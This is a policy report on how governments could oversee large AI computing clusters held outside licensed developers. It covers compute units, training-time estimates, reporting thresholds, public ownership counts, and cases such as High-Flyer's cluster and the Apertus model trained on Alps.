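# Oversight of large AI computing clusters held by universities, governments and firms outside licensed AI developers

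## Which clusters and owners fall outside rules for AI developers

Developers train advanced AI models on clusters, which are sets of specialised processors connected fast enough to work on a single job. A few technology companies own most of the world's supply, but universities, public agencies and firms in other industries own clusters too. Most laws on advanced AI apply to organisations that develop models, and some apply to companies that rent out computing power. An organisation that buys its own processors, runs them for its own purposes and sells no model may not have to tell anyone about them.

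Suppose a university, a government agency and a trading firm each own computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The university's scientists share its cluster, the agency runs forecasts, and the firm looks for patterns in prices. As long as none of them trains a model above a legal threshold, a regulator is unlikely to learn of their clusters through a law written for AI. A regulator who wanted a list would probably find the university's cluster first, because universities like to announce them. The agency's might appear in a budget, unless its work is secret. The trading firm has commercial reasons to keep quiet about its cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI hardware, lists control and data privacy among the reasons enterprises buy their own.

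Outside holders are universities, public bodies or firms that own a large cluster but are neither licensed AI developers nor commercial cloud providers.

### Units and training time

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the H100 or Google's TPU. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much computation a training run used, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures how fast a chip or cluster can compute. Legal thresholds for models are usually set in total FLOP, and those for clusters are usually set in FLOP/s.

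Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, sets one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI instead compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, which they process faster but less precisely. The two methods agree only for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so two counts of the same cluster may not match.

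US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Otherwise, a manufacturer could make a chip look twice as powerful by quoting its 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed. Each cluster in the example has a TPP of about 158 million.

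There is no agreed size at which a cluster counts as large. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the term only for the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if they are spread across many places. Scher and colleagues would monitor anything above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. They also set a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, because speed alone can be misleading. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a group of 50 older A100 chips that stays just under 16 H100-equivalents in speed but has 4,000 gigabytes of memory.

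How long a cluster needs for a training run follows from a simple formula:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The last term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 40% share is an assumption; Scher and colleagues used 50% in their cost estimates. At 40%, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^18 operations per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

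| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Rahman lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Those runs would take about ten days, two months and a little over six months, respectively, on the trading firm's cluster. These times are for one uninterrupted run on the whole cluster, with no failed attempts or prior experiments, so a real project would take longer. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut the times by up to half.

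### Three kinds of duty

A government can impose duties on those who train or release a model (developer duties), rent out computing power (provider duties), or own or acquire a cluster (possession duties). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining all three. Companies would have to notify the government before a frontier training run, report large cloud jobs for foreign customers, and report large data centres.

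California's frontier AI law places duties on developers. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that it applies to a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not require selling anything, so a cluster owner outside the licensed developers could in principle be covered. But an owner with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to devote the whole cluster to one run for 290 days to reach that threshold. The European Union's stricter duties start at 10^25 FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in about a month. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's falls below both thresholds. Developer duties also depend on the developer coming forward, and a regulator who has never heard of a cluster has little reason to ask what its owner trained on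 it.

Rules for cloud providers rely on one company to keep records on another's computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies renting out computing power should keep records, check who their customers are and report to authorities, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. The paper argues that providers could probably use the billing records and basic hardware data they already hold to distinguish a large training run from other work and estimate how much computation it used. These duties don't cover a university, government agency or trading firm that runs its own cluster, because it has no outside provider. The paper addresses part of this problem. To prevent AI companies from avoiding the rules by classing their computing as internal, it defines a provider broadly enough to include firms such as Meta that mostly serve themselves.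 Legislators could extend that definition to a trading firm, but the firm would then be keeping records on itself.

A US rule of November 2026 imposes duties on suppliers and data centres. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will give customers tied to China, or to certain other countries, remote access to more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 760 H100s. The trading firm owns 13 times as much, but the remote-access licence requirement does not apply if the firm lets no such customer use its cluster.

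A rule covers outside holders simply for having the chips only if it applies to possession. The United States proposed such a rule in September 2024. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024), the Commerce Department would have required reports from entities "developing, acquiring, or possessing" advanced models and computing clusters. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that the reports would have been quarterly, that only training runs and clusters above set computational thresholds would have counted, and that covered persons with nothing to declare would have had to confirm it. Still, outside holders do not seem to have been officials' main concern. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement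 for Advanced AI Developers* names major AI developers and compute providers as the respondents to a similar mandatory survey the department had already run. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November 2024, and President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025.

Some duties apply to the building that houses a cluster. *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill now before Congress that would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads, so a data centre holding only that cluster would not have to report.

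### How far governments license developers

"Licensed developer" here means an AI developer already covered by a licensing, registration or safety-reporting scheme. Very few developers hold a licence in the legal sense.

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a review of the most capable models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and short of formal licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it amounts to licensing in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public use. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials agreed to a wider one. This looks much like licensing,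 but without published rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the framework was still not public. Just Security pointed out that a formal permit system would need a basis in statute, and the order cites none.

State laws are firmer but require less. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and yearly audits in Illinois begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, which also reports that no mandatory federal bill has passed. China may come closest to licensing in the ordinary sense. The James Madison Institute, a US think tank that opposes pre-approval, writes that the Chinese government holds a veto over which AI products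 its citizens can use. A veto on products may not apply to a firm that trains a model and keeps it in-house.

### Five things a regulator may want to know

A regulator may want to know whether a cluster exists, where it is, how large it is, who owns it and what it is used for. From the cluster's size, the regulator can use the training-time formula to calculate an upper limit on what the owner could have trained in a given period, but not whether the owner trained anything at all. Knowing the owner's name and the cluster's address lets the regulator write to the owner and send an inspector to the site. Most AI rules ultimately concern what a cluster is used for, which can differ completely between two clusters of the same size and ownership.

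Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* uses separate datasets for how much computing power exists in the world, who owns it and who uses it. The ownership data assign rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, so they do not show who uses those chips. Epoch AI also does not record which country the chips are in. The data on use cover five leading AI developers and no outside holders.

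A list of clusters also goes out of date when chips are moved. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported AI chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*.

### Whether outside holders matter

The main reason for concern is that reaching a given level of capability takes less computation each year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate, from a 2024 study of language models, that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, and they conclude that the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. If the trend has held since December 2024, training a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 now takes about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100-equivalents can supply in 11 days. The factor of three is an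 average over past years, and an outside holder benefits only if it has the newer methods and people who can use them. Published research and open models make that easier. A holder can also start from a model that someone else has trained. Scher and colleagues would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 H100-equivalents can supply in seven hours.

Clusters can also change hands or purpose. An owner who bought chips for protein research can still lend them, sell them or train a language model on them. Governments also redirect their own machines. The 2025 executive order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) makes the supercomputers of US national laboratories part of a platform that must be able to support large-scale model training.

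Several small holders could in theory pool their chips over the internet. Rahman simulated a developer who splits a training run among sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, with ordinary 100-megabit connections and up to two years to finish. Two sites with $1.6 million of hardware were enough to pass 10^24 FLOP, and 34 sites with about $31 million reached 10^25. A run of 10^26 needed 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the resulting model was only as good as one trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single well-run cluster. These figures are projections from smaller experiments, and they concern a well-funded developer determined to evade the rules. They suggest that a size threshold for single clusters gives less assurance on its own than it appears to.

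These clusters, however, are a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so a cluster of 10,000 was less than a tenth of one percent of it. The total has grown quickly since. Shipments of a single line of chips, the TPUs that Broadcom supplies, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is enough for a new university-sized cluster of 10,000 about every 11 hours. Oversight concerned mainly with the most capable models should start with the companies buying those chips.

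Most outside holders also seem to be doing what they say they do. National laboratories run conventional scientific simulations alongside their AI research, and a shared university machine could not run one training job for a month without turning away other users, who would notice. A private firm that doesn't answer to such users offers less reassurance. Oversight also has drawbacks, which grow as the threshold falls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that checking small-scale computing could mean intruding on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware.

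These objections seem stronger against inspecting outside holders than against asking them to report. A duty to report chip holdings, with a threshold below 10,000 H100-equivalents, would require the trading firm to file a periodic notice. An inspector checking what the firm runs on its chips might need to see its trading code.

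## Public counts of who owns large AI clusters

Because there is no general duty to report large clusters, most of what is known about who owns them comes from researchers using public information. Some researchers compile announcements of individual clusters into lists, which give names and sizes but miss most of the world's AI chips. Others start from chip makers' sales and divide the total among buyers, which accounts for nearly all the chips but identifies only a few very large owners. A trading firm's cluster may be missing from the lists and be counted in the sales total only among chips with no named owner.

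### Counting clusters from announcements

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most thorough public count of clusters. The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and also searched country by country. They used a language model to extract cluster names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which left about 2,500 possible clusters to check. They added machines from existing lists and from reports on how developers trained their models. Where a list gave only the number of processor cores, they divided it by the cores per chip to get the number of chips. They ended up with about 500 clusters from 2019 onwards and 225 older ones.

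To qualify for Epoch AI's dataset, a cluster had to be on one campus and have at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading AI cluster when it started up. The threshold therefore rises as the leading cluster grows. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, when the leader was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips that the AI developer xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. Today the same rule would exclude a new cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The two biggest AI sites had a combined 2.12 million in November 2026, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), so the larger has at least 1.06 million, and 1% of that is 10,600. Epoch AI has since renamed the dataset to reflect broader coverage, so it may still include clusters below the threshold.

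The dataset gives computing power and a start date for more than 95% of the clusters in the analysis, but a location for only some of them. Chinese entries are less useful to a regulator because the public version omits their names and rounds their figures to one significant digit. These details were withheld because some Chinese web pages had disappeared or turned into malware after public reports cited them.

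Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI cluster capacity. They checked its coverage by comparing their totals with outside estimates of how many chips exist. The dataset included 20–37% of the H100s and closely related H200s made by the end of 2024, but under 4% of Google's TPUs. It included 43% of Meta's H100s and none of the 180,000 that public reports attribute to Apple. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from Air Street Press, an investor's publication, has a similar gap. It lists about 461,000 working chips of the H100's generation as of July 2026, while Nvidia had made between 2.5 and 4.5 million by the end of 2024.

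Companies have reasons to stay off public lists of AI clusters. A firm may announce its biggest cluster to impress investors and keep quiet about the rest so that rivals can't judge its position. Chinese firms may also want to avoid the attention of US regulators. Governments tend to be more open about their projects, and Pilz and colleagues think their data cover government clusters much better than company clusters.

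### A smaller share of a larger total

Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and clusters with mixed ownership make up the rest.

The total computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, against 2.7 for private clusters, according to Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) in *GPU Clusters*. Over six years, those rates multiply computing power by 34 and 387 respectively. If public owners had 60 units of computing power in 2019 and companies had 40, public owners would have about 2,000 units six years later and companies about 15,500. The public share would have dropped from 60% to 12%, close to the reported figure, even though public owners had 34 times as much computing power as before.

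The growth matters more for oversight than the share, because what an owner can train depends on the size of its own cluster. The shares also don't show how much outside holders own, because the public category combines universities with national laboratories, and the private one combines xAI with any oil company or bank that announced a cluster. Since the count misses more private clusters than public ones, the true private share is probably above 80%.

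### Universities and national projects

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares high-performance computing (HPC) at more than 50 US research institutions with that at national laboratories and in industry. It counts systems that can perform at least 100 trillion operations per second or have at least 100 GPUs (processors such as the H100), and excludes temporary cloud allocations. It estimates annual growth of about 18% for university clusters, 43% for national laboratories and 78% for industry. These rates are much lower than those reported by Pilz and colleagues, probably because the survey includes many ordinary scientific machines.

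Most of the university systems in the survey are small by AI standards. Texas A&M was spending $45 million on a cluster of 760 chips of the H100's generation, and Shu and colleagues expected it to be among the most powerful AI machines at any North American university. A university with 10,000 H100s would have 13 times as many chips. The main exception is Horizon, a machine planned for the University of Texas at Austin in 2025–2026. It would have a substantial AI component and about ten times the performance of the university's current flagship.

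Ownership on a campus can also be hard to determine. Some universities run "condominium" clusters, in which individual faculty members own some of the computers in a shared machine. A reporting duty based on possession would have to specify whether the professor or the university reports these computers.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They found projects in 123 countries. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, so the data do not cover the past two years of building.

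The paper examines how far the US government could reach foreign data centres through the American companies that run them. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which made up 5% of the investment. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the investment. Knowing the operator would not always show who owns the chips, because the paper also counts companies that only provide cloud services at a site as operators.

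Nearly all the projects described as supercomputers belonged to public bodies or public-private partnerships. This may partly be because the search asked about sovereign projects, and so was unlikely to turn up a manufacturer that bought chips for its own laboratory. Most projects did not publish a chip count, so the paper uses investment as a stand-in for computing power. That works for rough comparisons between countries, but a regulator could not use it to tell whether a particular site exceeds a threshold in H100-equivalents, because the same sum might pay for AI chips or for ordinary web servers.

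### The Top500 list

The Top500 is a ranking of supercomputers published every June and November. Owners who want to be listed run LINPACK, a test that solves a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, and submit their scores. The November 2026 list required a score of at least 2.86 petaflop/s (1 petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second), according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Judging by the scores of listed machines, about 70 H100-class chips would be enough to reach that score.

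A cluster of 10,000 H100s would therefore rank around tenth in the world. The trading firm is absent because entry is voluntary and means taking the cluster off paying work to run the test. Pilz and colleagues point out that cloud companies mostly stay away for the same reason. Only 27 machines joined in November 2026, the fewest in the list's history. ITPro attributes the drop to AI data centres buying up memory and other parts.

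A voluntary list like the TOP500 can miss some of the fastest machines, as it has in China. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid US sanctions. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several machines in the fastest class that were not on the list. The list that month included 18 Chinese systems and 163 from the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). In June 2026 a Chinese machine, LineShine, entered the list in first place. It is in the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen and draws about 42 megawatts, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

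The ranking is also a poor guide to AI capability because developers train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have fairly similar LINPACK scores, but Pilz and colleagues calculate that Eagle, which uses H100s, is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. LineShine, which has no AI chips, reached 7.9 exaflop/s (7.9 × 10^18 operations per second) on a test that allows less precise numbers. That is roughly the rated 16-bit speed of 8,000 H100s.

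### Dividing chip sales among owners

To estimate who owns AI chips, Epoch AI first calculates how many each maker has sold, using the maker's revenue and estimated average prices. It then divides the total among buyers.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses different evidence for each kind of buyer. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half divides among Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, and Epoch AI checks the results against what the companies spend on equipment. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those companies. For CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, it uses chip counts and power capacity from financial filings, and for xAI it uses the estimated capacity of the company's data centres. It assigns chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market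 to a single group of Chinese customers, and everything left over to a group called "Other".

Epoch AI concludes that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, and all Chinese customers together held just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips.

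In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's estimates to ask how many chips an international agreement might miss. They write that, of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, while 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other owners.

The figures seem to be in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. The five largest companies' 71% share is 14.3 million. Adding Epoch AI's estimates for CoreWeave (852,000) and xAI (550,000) gives 15.7 million. If the traced total was calculated this way, "traced" means assigned to one of these seven AI and cloud companies. Every other holder outside China would then be in the untraced 3.36 million. That is about 17% of the world total and would be enough for 336 clusters of 10,000.

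These numbers are for the end of 2025, the latest quarter in Epoch AI's published analysis. Quarterly sales of computing power have been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so the remainder is probably larger by now.

### Why an untraced chip is not a hidden chip

Chips in the "Other" group may have owners who are open about having them. Tesla is in this group, although it told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. The group also includes US national laboratories and companies in other industries that buy their own chips, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch AI thinks that dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the remaining Nvidia chips, and cloud companies have to advertise to find customers. Some chips will also be on their way from a server maker to a buyer, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer,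 and installation can take weeks or months longer.

The group is calculated as a remainder, so it also includes the errors in every other estimate. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips before calculating the remainder. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) puts the overcount at about 1 million H100-equivalents, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000. The error was in the public data for a few days.

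Some of the remainder is probably concealed. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, so hidden facilities could exist. That is reasonable, but the size of the remainder is very weak evidence that any particular hidden facility exists.

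Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI had placed only 15% of the 20.2 million in identified facilities, using permits, company documents and satellite images. By November 2026, Epoch AI's catalogue had grown to 96 sites with 15.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro, but it concentrates on the largest AI data centres. A chip registry would record owners and locations directly, so nobody would have to infer them from sales.

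### The largest known outside holders

The table below lists the largest outside clusters for which public sources give enough detail to estimate size in H100-equivalents. Only a few owners publish a figure that converts directly. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing one H100-class processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, can perform 20 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. That is about as many as 10,000 H100s can perform.

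Other cluster sizes come from comparing Top500 scores between machines with the same kind of chip. HPC7, owned by the Italian oil company Eni, has the same design as El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and scores 32% as high. El Capitan has about 44,000 H100-equivalents, so HPC7 should have about 14,000. Such estimates could easily be off by 10–20%.

| Cluster and owner | Kind of owner | H100-equivalents | Basis | Date of evidence | Source |
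|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, ETH Zurich (Switzerland) | University | 10,000 | Score compared with JUPITER | June 2026 | IT-Online |
| Texas A&M (US), planned | University | 760 | Chip count | 2025 | Shu and colleagues |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore (US) | Public body | 44,000 | 22% of Colossus | March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| JUPITER, Jülich (Germany) | Public body | 23,500 | Chip count | July 2026 | Air Street Press |
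| Frontier, Oak Ridge (US) | Public body | 15,000 | Chip count × speed per chip | 2025 | Shu and colleagues; Pilz and colleagues |
| Lux, Oak Ridge (US) | Public body | 10,000 | Published 8-bit speed | November 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Hangang, KISTI (South Korea) | Public body | 8,000 | Score compared with JUPITER | November 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Cortex, Tesla (US) | Carmaker | 66,000 | Outside estimate | July 2026 | Air Street Press |
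| HPC7, Eni (Italy) | Oil company | 14,000 | Score compared with El Capitan | June 2026 | IT-Online |
| HPC6, Eni (Italy) | Oil company | 5,000 | Score compared with Frontier | June 2026 | IT-Online |

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs Alps, is part of ETH Zurich but serves researchers across the country, so Alps could also count as a public body's machine. Tesla is also a borderline case, because it trains its own driving software and might reasonably count as an AI developer. The estimate for Tesla's Cortex cluster is little more than half of the 120,000 H100-equivalents that the company reported in total nine months earlier. Either Tesla has other large clusters or one of the figures is wrong.

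Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, is missing from the table because its size is too uncertain. It uses Intel chips, and Pilz and colleagues attribute only 0.3% of the total performance in their data, or about 3,000 H100-equivalents, to all chips of that model. That looks far too low for the fourth-ranked machine on the Top500, whose chips Intel also designed for AI work. A different conversion might put Aurora near the top of the table. The table also has no Chinese clusters, because their names are withheld from the public data.

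The private firms in the table are a carmaker that reports to investors and an oil company, Eni, that enters the Top500. The table includes no banks, trading firms, drug companies or intelligence agencies, though some of them may well own clusters as large as Eni's. The public counts can't rule this out, and an outside holder could stay off them just by avoiding publicity.

Public information usually establishes the owner, location and approximate size of the clusters in these counts, but includes much less about how they are used. Lux is better documented than most. It offers 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one of its computers running for an hour), half of which go to the Genesis Mission, the US government programme for AI in science. But these figures describe how the laboratory divides the time, and an outsider could not tell from them whether a particular project is training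 a large model.

All these machines are much smaller than the largest AI sites. Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's owner SpaceX, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, have an average of 1.06 million H100-equivalents. El Capitan has about 4% of that average and Alps about 1%. The ten clusters in the table together have less than a tenth of the two sites' combined capacity.

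Several could still train a model large enough to meet existing thresholds. Under the training-time formula and the same 40% assumption, JUPITER could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, where the European Union's stricter duties begin, in about 12 days. El Capitan could reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 66 days.

Public clusters may soon be much larger. Air Street Press reports that Argonne's planned Solstice and Equinox systems would have 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in total, but it did not yet count them as deployed in July 2026. Epoch AI treats 100,000 Blackwells at Abilene as roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the two systems would have about 275,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times as many as El Capitan.

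## Clusters outside AI companies that have trained large models

Public counts of clusters rarely include what they are used for, but some owners have published this information themselves. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer bought AI chips for trading and research, and later set up the AI company DeepSeek. Swiss public institutions trained a language model called Apertus on the Alps supercomputer. Researchers have trained several fairly small models on the US Department of Energy's Aurora supercomputer, and the department plans to add a far larger supercomputer called Solstice.

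### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer uses machine learning to choose its trades. By its own account, it built a first cluster of about 1,100 GPUs in 2019 and 2020. It started building a second, Fire-Flyer 2, in 2021 with a budget of 1 billion yuan (about $155 million). *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, gives the size of Fire-Flyer 2 as 10,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Their combined 16-bit speed equals that of about 3,200 H100s. The count of 10,000 dates from 2024, so the fund may have had a different number of chips in 2021. High-Flyer could buy A100s without a US licence until autumn 2022, when the United States began restricting their sale to China.

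The engineers used A100s that plug into standard server slots instead of Nvidia's own more tightly connected machines, and got 80% of the performance for about half the construction cost. They also wrote their own software for moving data between chips and handling hardware failures, so the fund's investment produced skills useful for training language models.

A regulator who followed the Chinese business press could have known who owned the cluster and roughly how large it was before DeepSeek existed as a company. In May 2023 the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, and that High-Flyer was one of them. The fund had announced in April that it would start a group to work on general AI, and the group became DeepSeek in July.

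Analysts usually estimate the computation used to train a language model with a simple rule:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the parameter.

DeepSeek's January 2024 report on its Coder models, which write software, lists clusters of A100s and H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. The A100s were probably High-Flyer's, though the report does not name their owner. The largest Coder model has 33 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about eight times as much. DeepSeek reported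 training it on 2,048 H800s for 2.79 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or about 57 days.

All these figures come from the two companies. Their total stocks of chips are much less certain. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. That is about 24 times the number it reported using for V3, but the two figures are compatible because the V3 figure covers only a single training run.

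No AI law seems to have required High-Flyer to report its chips when it bought them. The European and Californian thresholds came later. China's veto over AI products could apply to DeepSeek's chatbot but not to the fund's earlier purchase of chips.

### Apertus on Alps

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and its suppliers announced the Alps supercomputer in April 2021, the same year High-Flyer began Fire-Flyer 2. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that its main part has 10,752 GH200 chips, slightly more than the 10,000 H100-equivalents estimated from its Top500 score. Since early 2024, Alps has hosted separate platforms for simulation, weather forecasting and machine learning. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne, began training the Apertus language model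 on Alps in early 2025 and released it that September.

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, give a slightly higher figure of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The simple rule gives a lower figure because it leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage. Apertus has 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and was trained on passages of 4,096 tokens. Attention adds about 12 × 80 × 8,192 × 4,096 operations per token, or roughly 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the whole run.

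The run took about 6 million GPU-hours on 2,048 to 4,096 chips. Dividing the total computation by the GPU-hours shows that each chip averaged about 32% of its rated speed, below the 40% assumed in earlier calculations. A regulator using 40% would have expected the run to need about a fifth fewer GPU-hours. The actual total was higher than 6 million, because that figure excludes failures and downtime.

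Training Apertus used 67% of the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's stricter duties begin, and 7% of California's threshold. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips if the system worked properly. At that pace, another six weeks of training would have passed the EU threshold.

The Swiss team has since trained the model further. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 1.5 million more GPU-hours of main training for the 70-billion-parameter version. If those hours yielded as much computation per hour as the first 6 million, they added about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP and brought the total to 8.4 × 10^24. The project received 9 million GPU-hours in total, which could supply just over 10^25 FLOP at the same rate. But the allocation also had to cover smaller models, tests and experiments, so whether a project like this crosses the European threshold could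 depend on which work counts under the law.

Developers calculate their models' training compute themselves. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, adds up the compute used in each training phase, gets a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and concludes that the stricter European duties do not apply. An outsider can check such a conclusion only if the developer publishes the model's size, the amount of training data or the hours of computing. The Apertus team published all three, along with its training code.

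The Swiss team designed the models to comply with the data provisions of the EU's AI Act, which concern models and their training data. None of the developer duties described so far would have required the Swiss centre to report the Alps cluster.

#### Who could notice the training run

A shared machine can host a long training run without stopping everyone else's work. Training Apertus used at most 38% of the GH200 chips in Alps. The centre's software divides the machine into separate clusters, and staff could move computers between them to speed up the training. They could also postpone updates on the computers training Apertus while installing them elsewhere. Other users might have noticed the reduced capacity, but they could still run their jobs.

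They did notice some of the preparation. Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours with the best settings, but it put such a load on the shared storage that other users temporarily had less access to their files.

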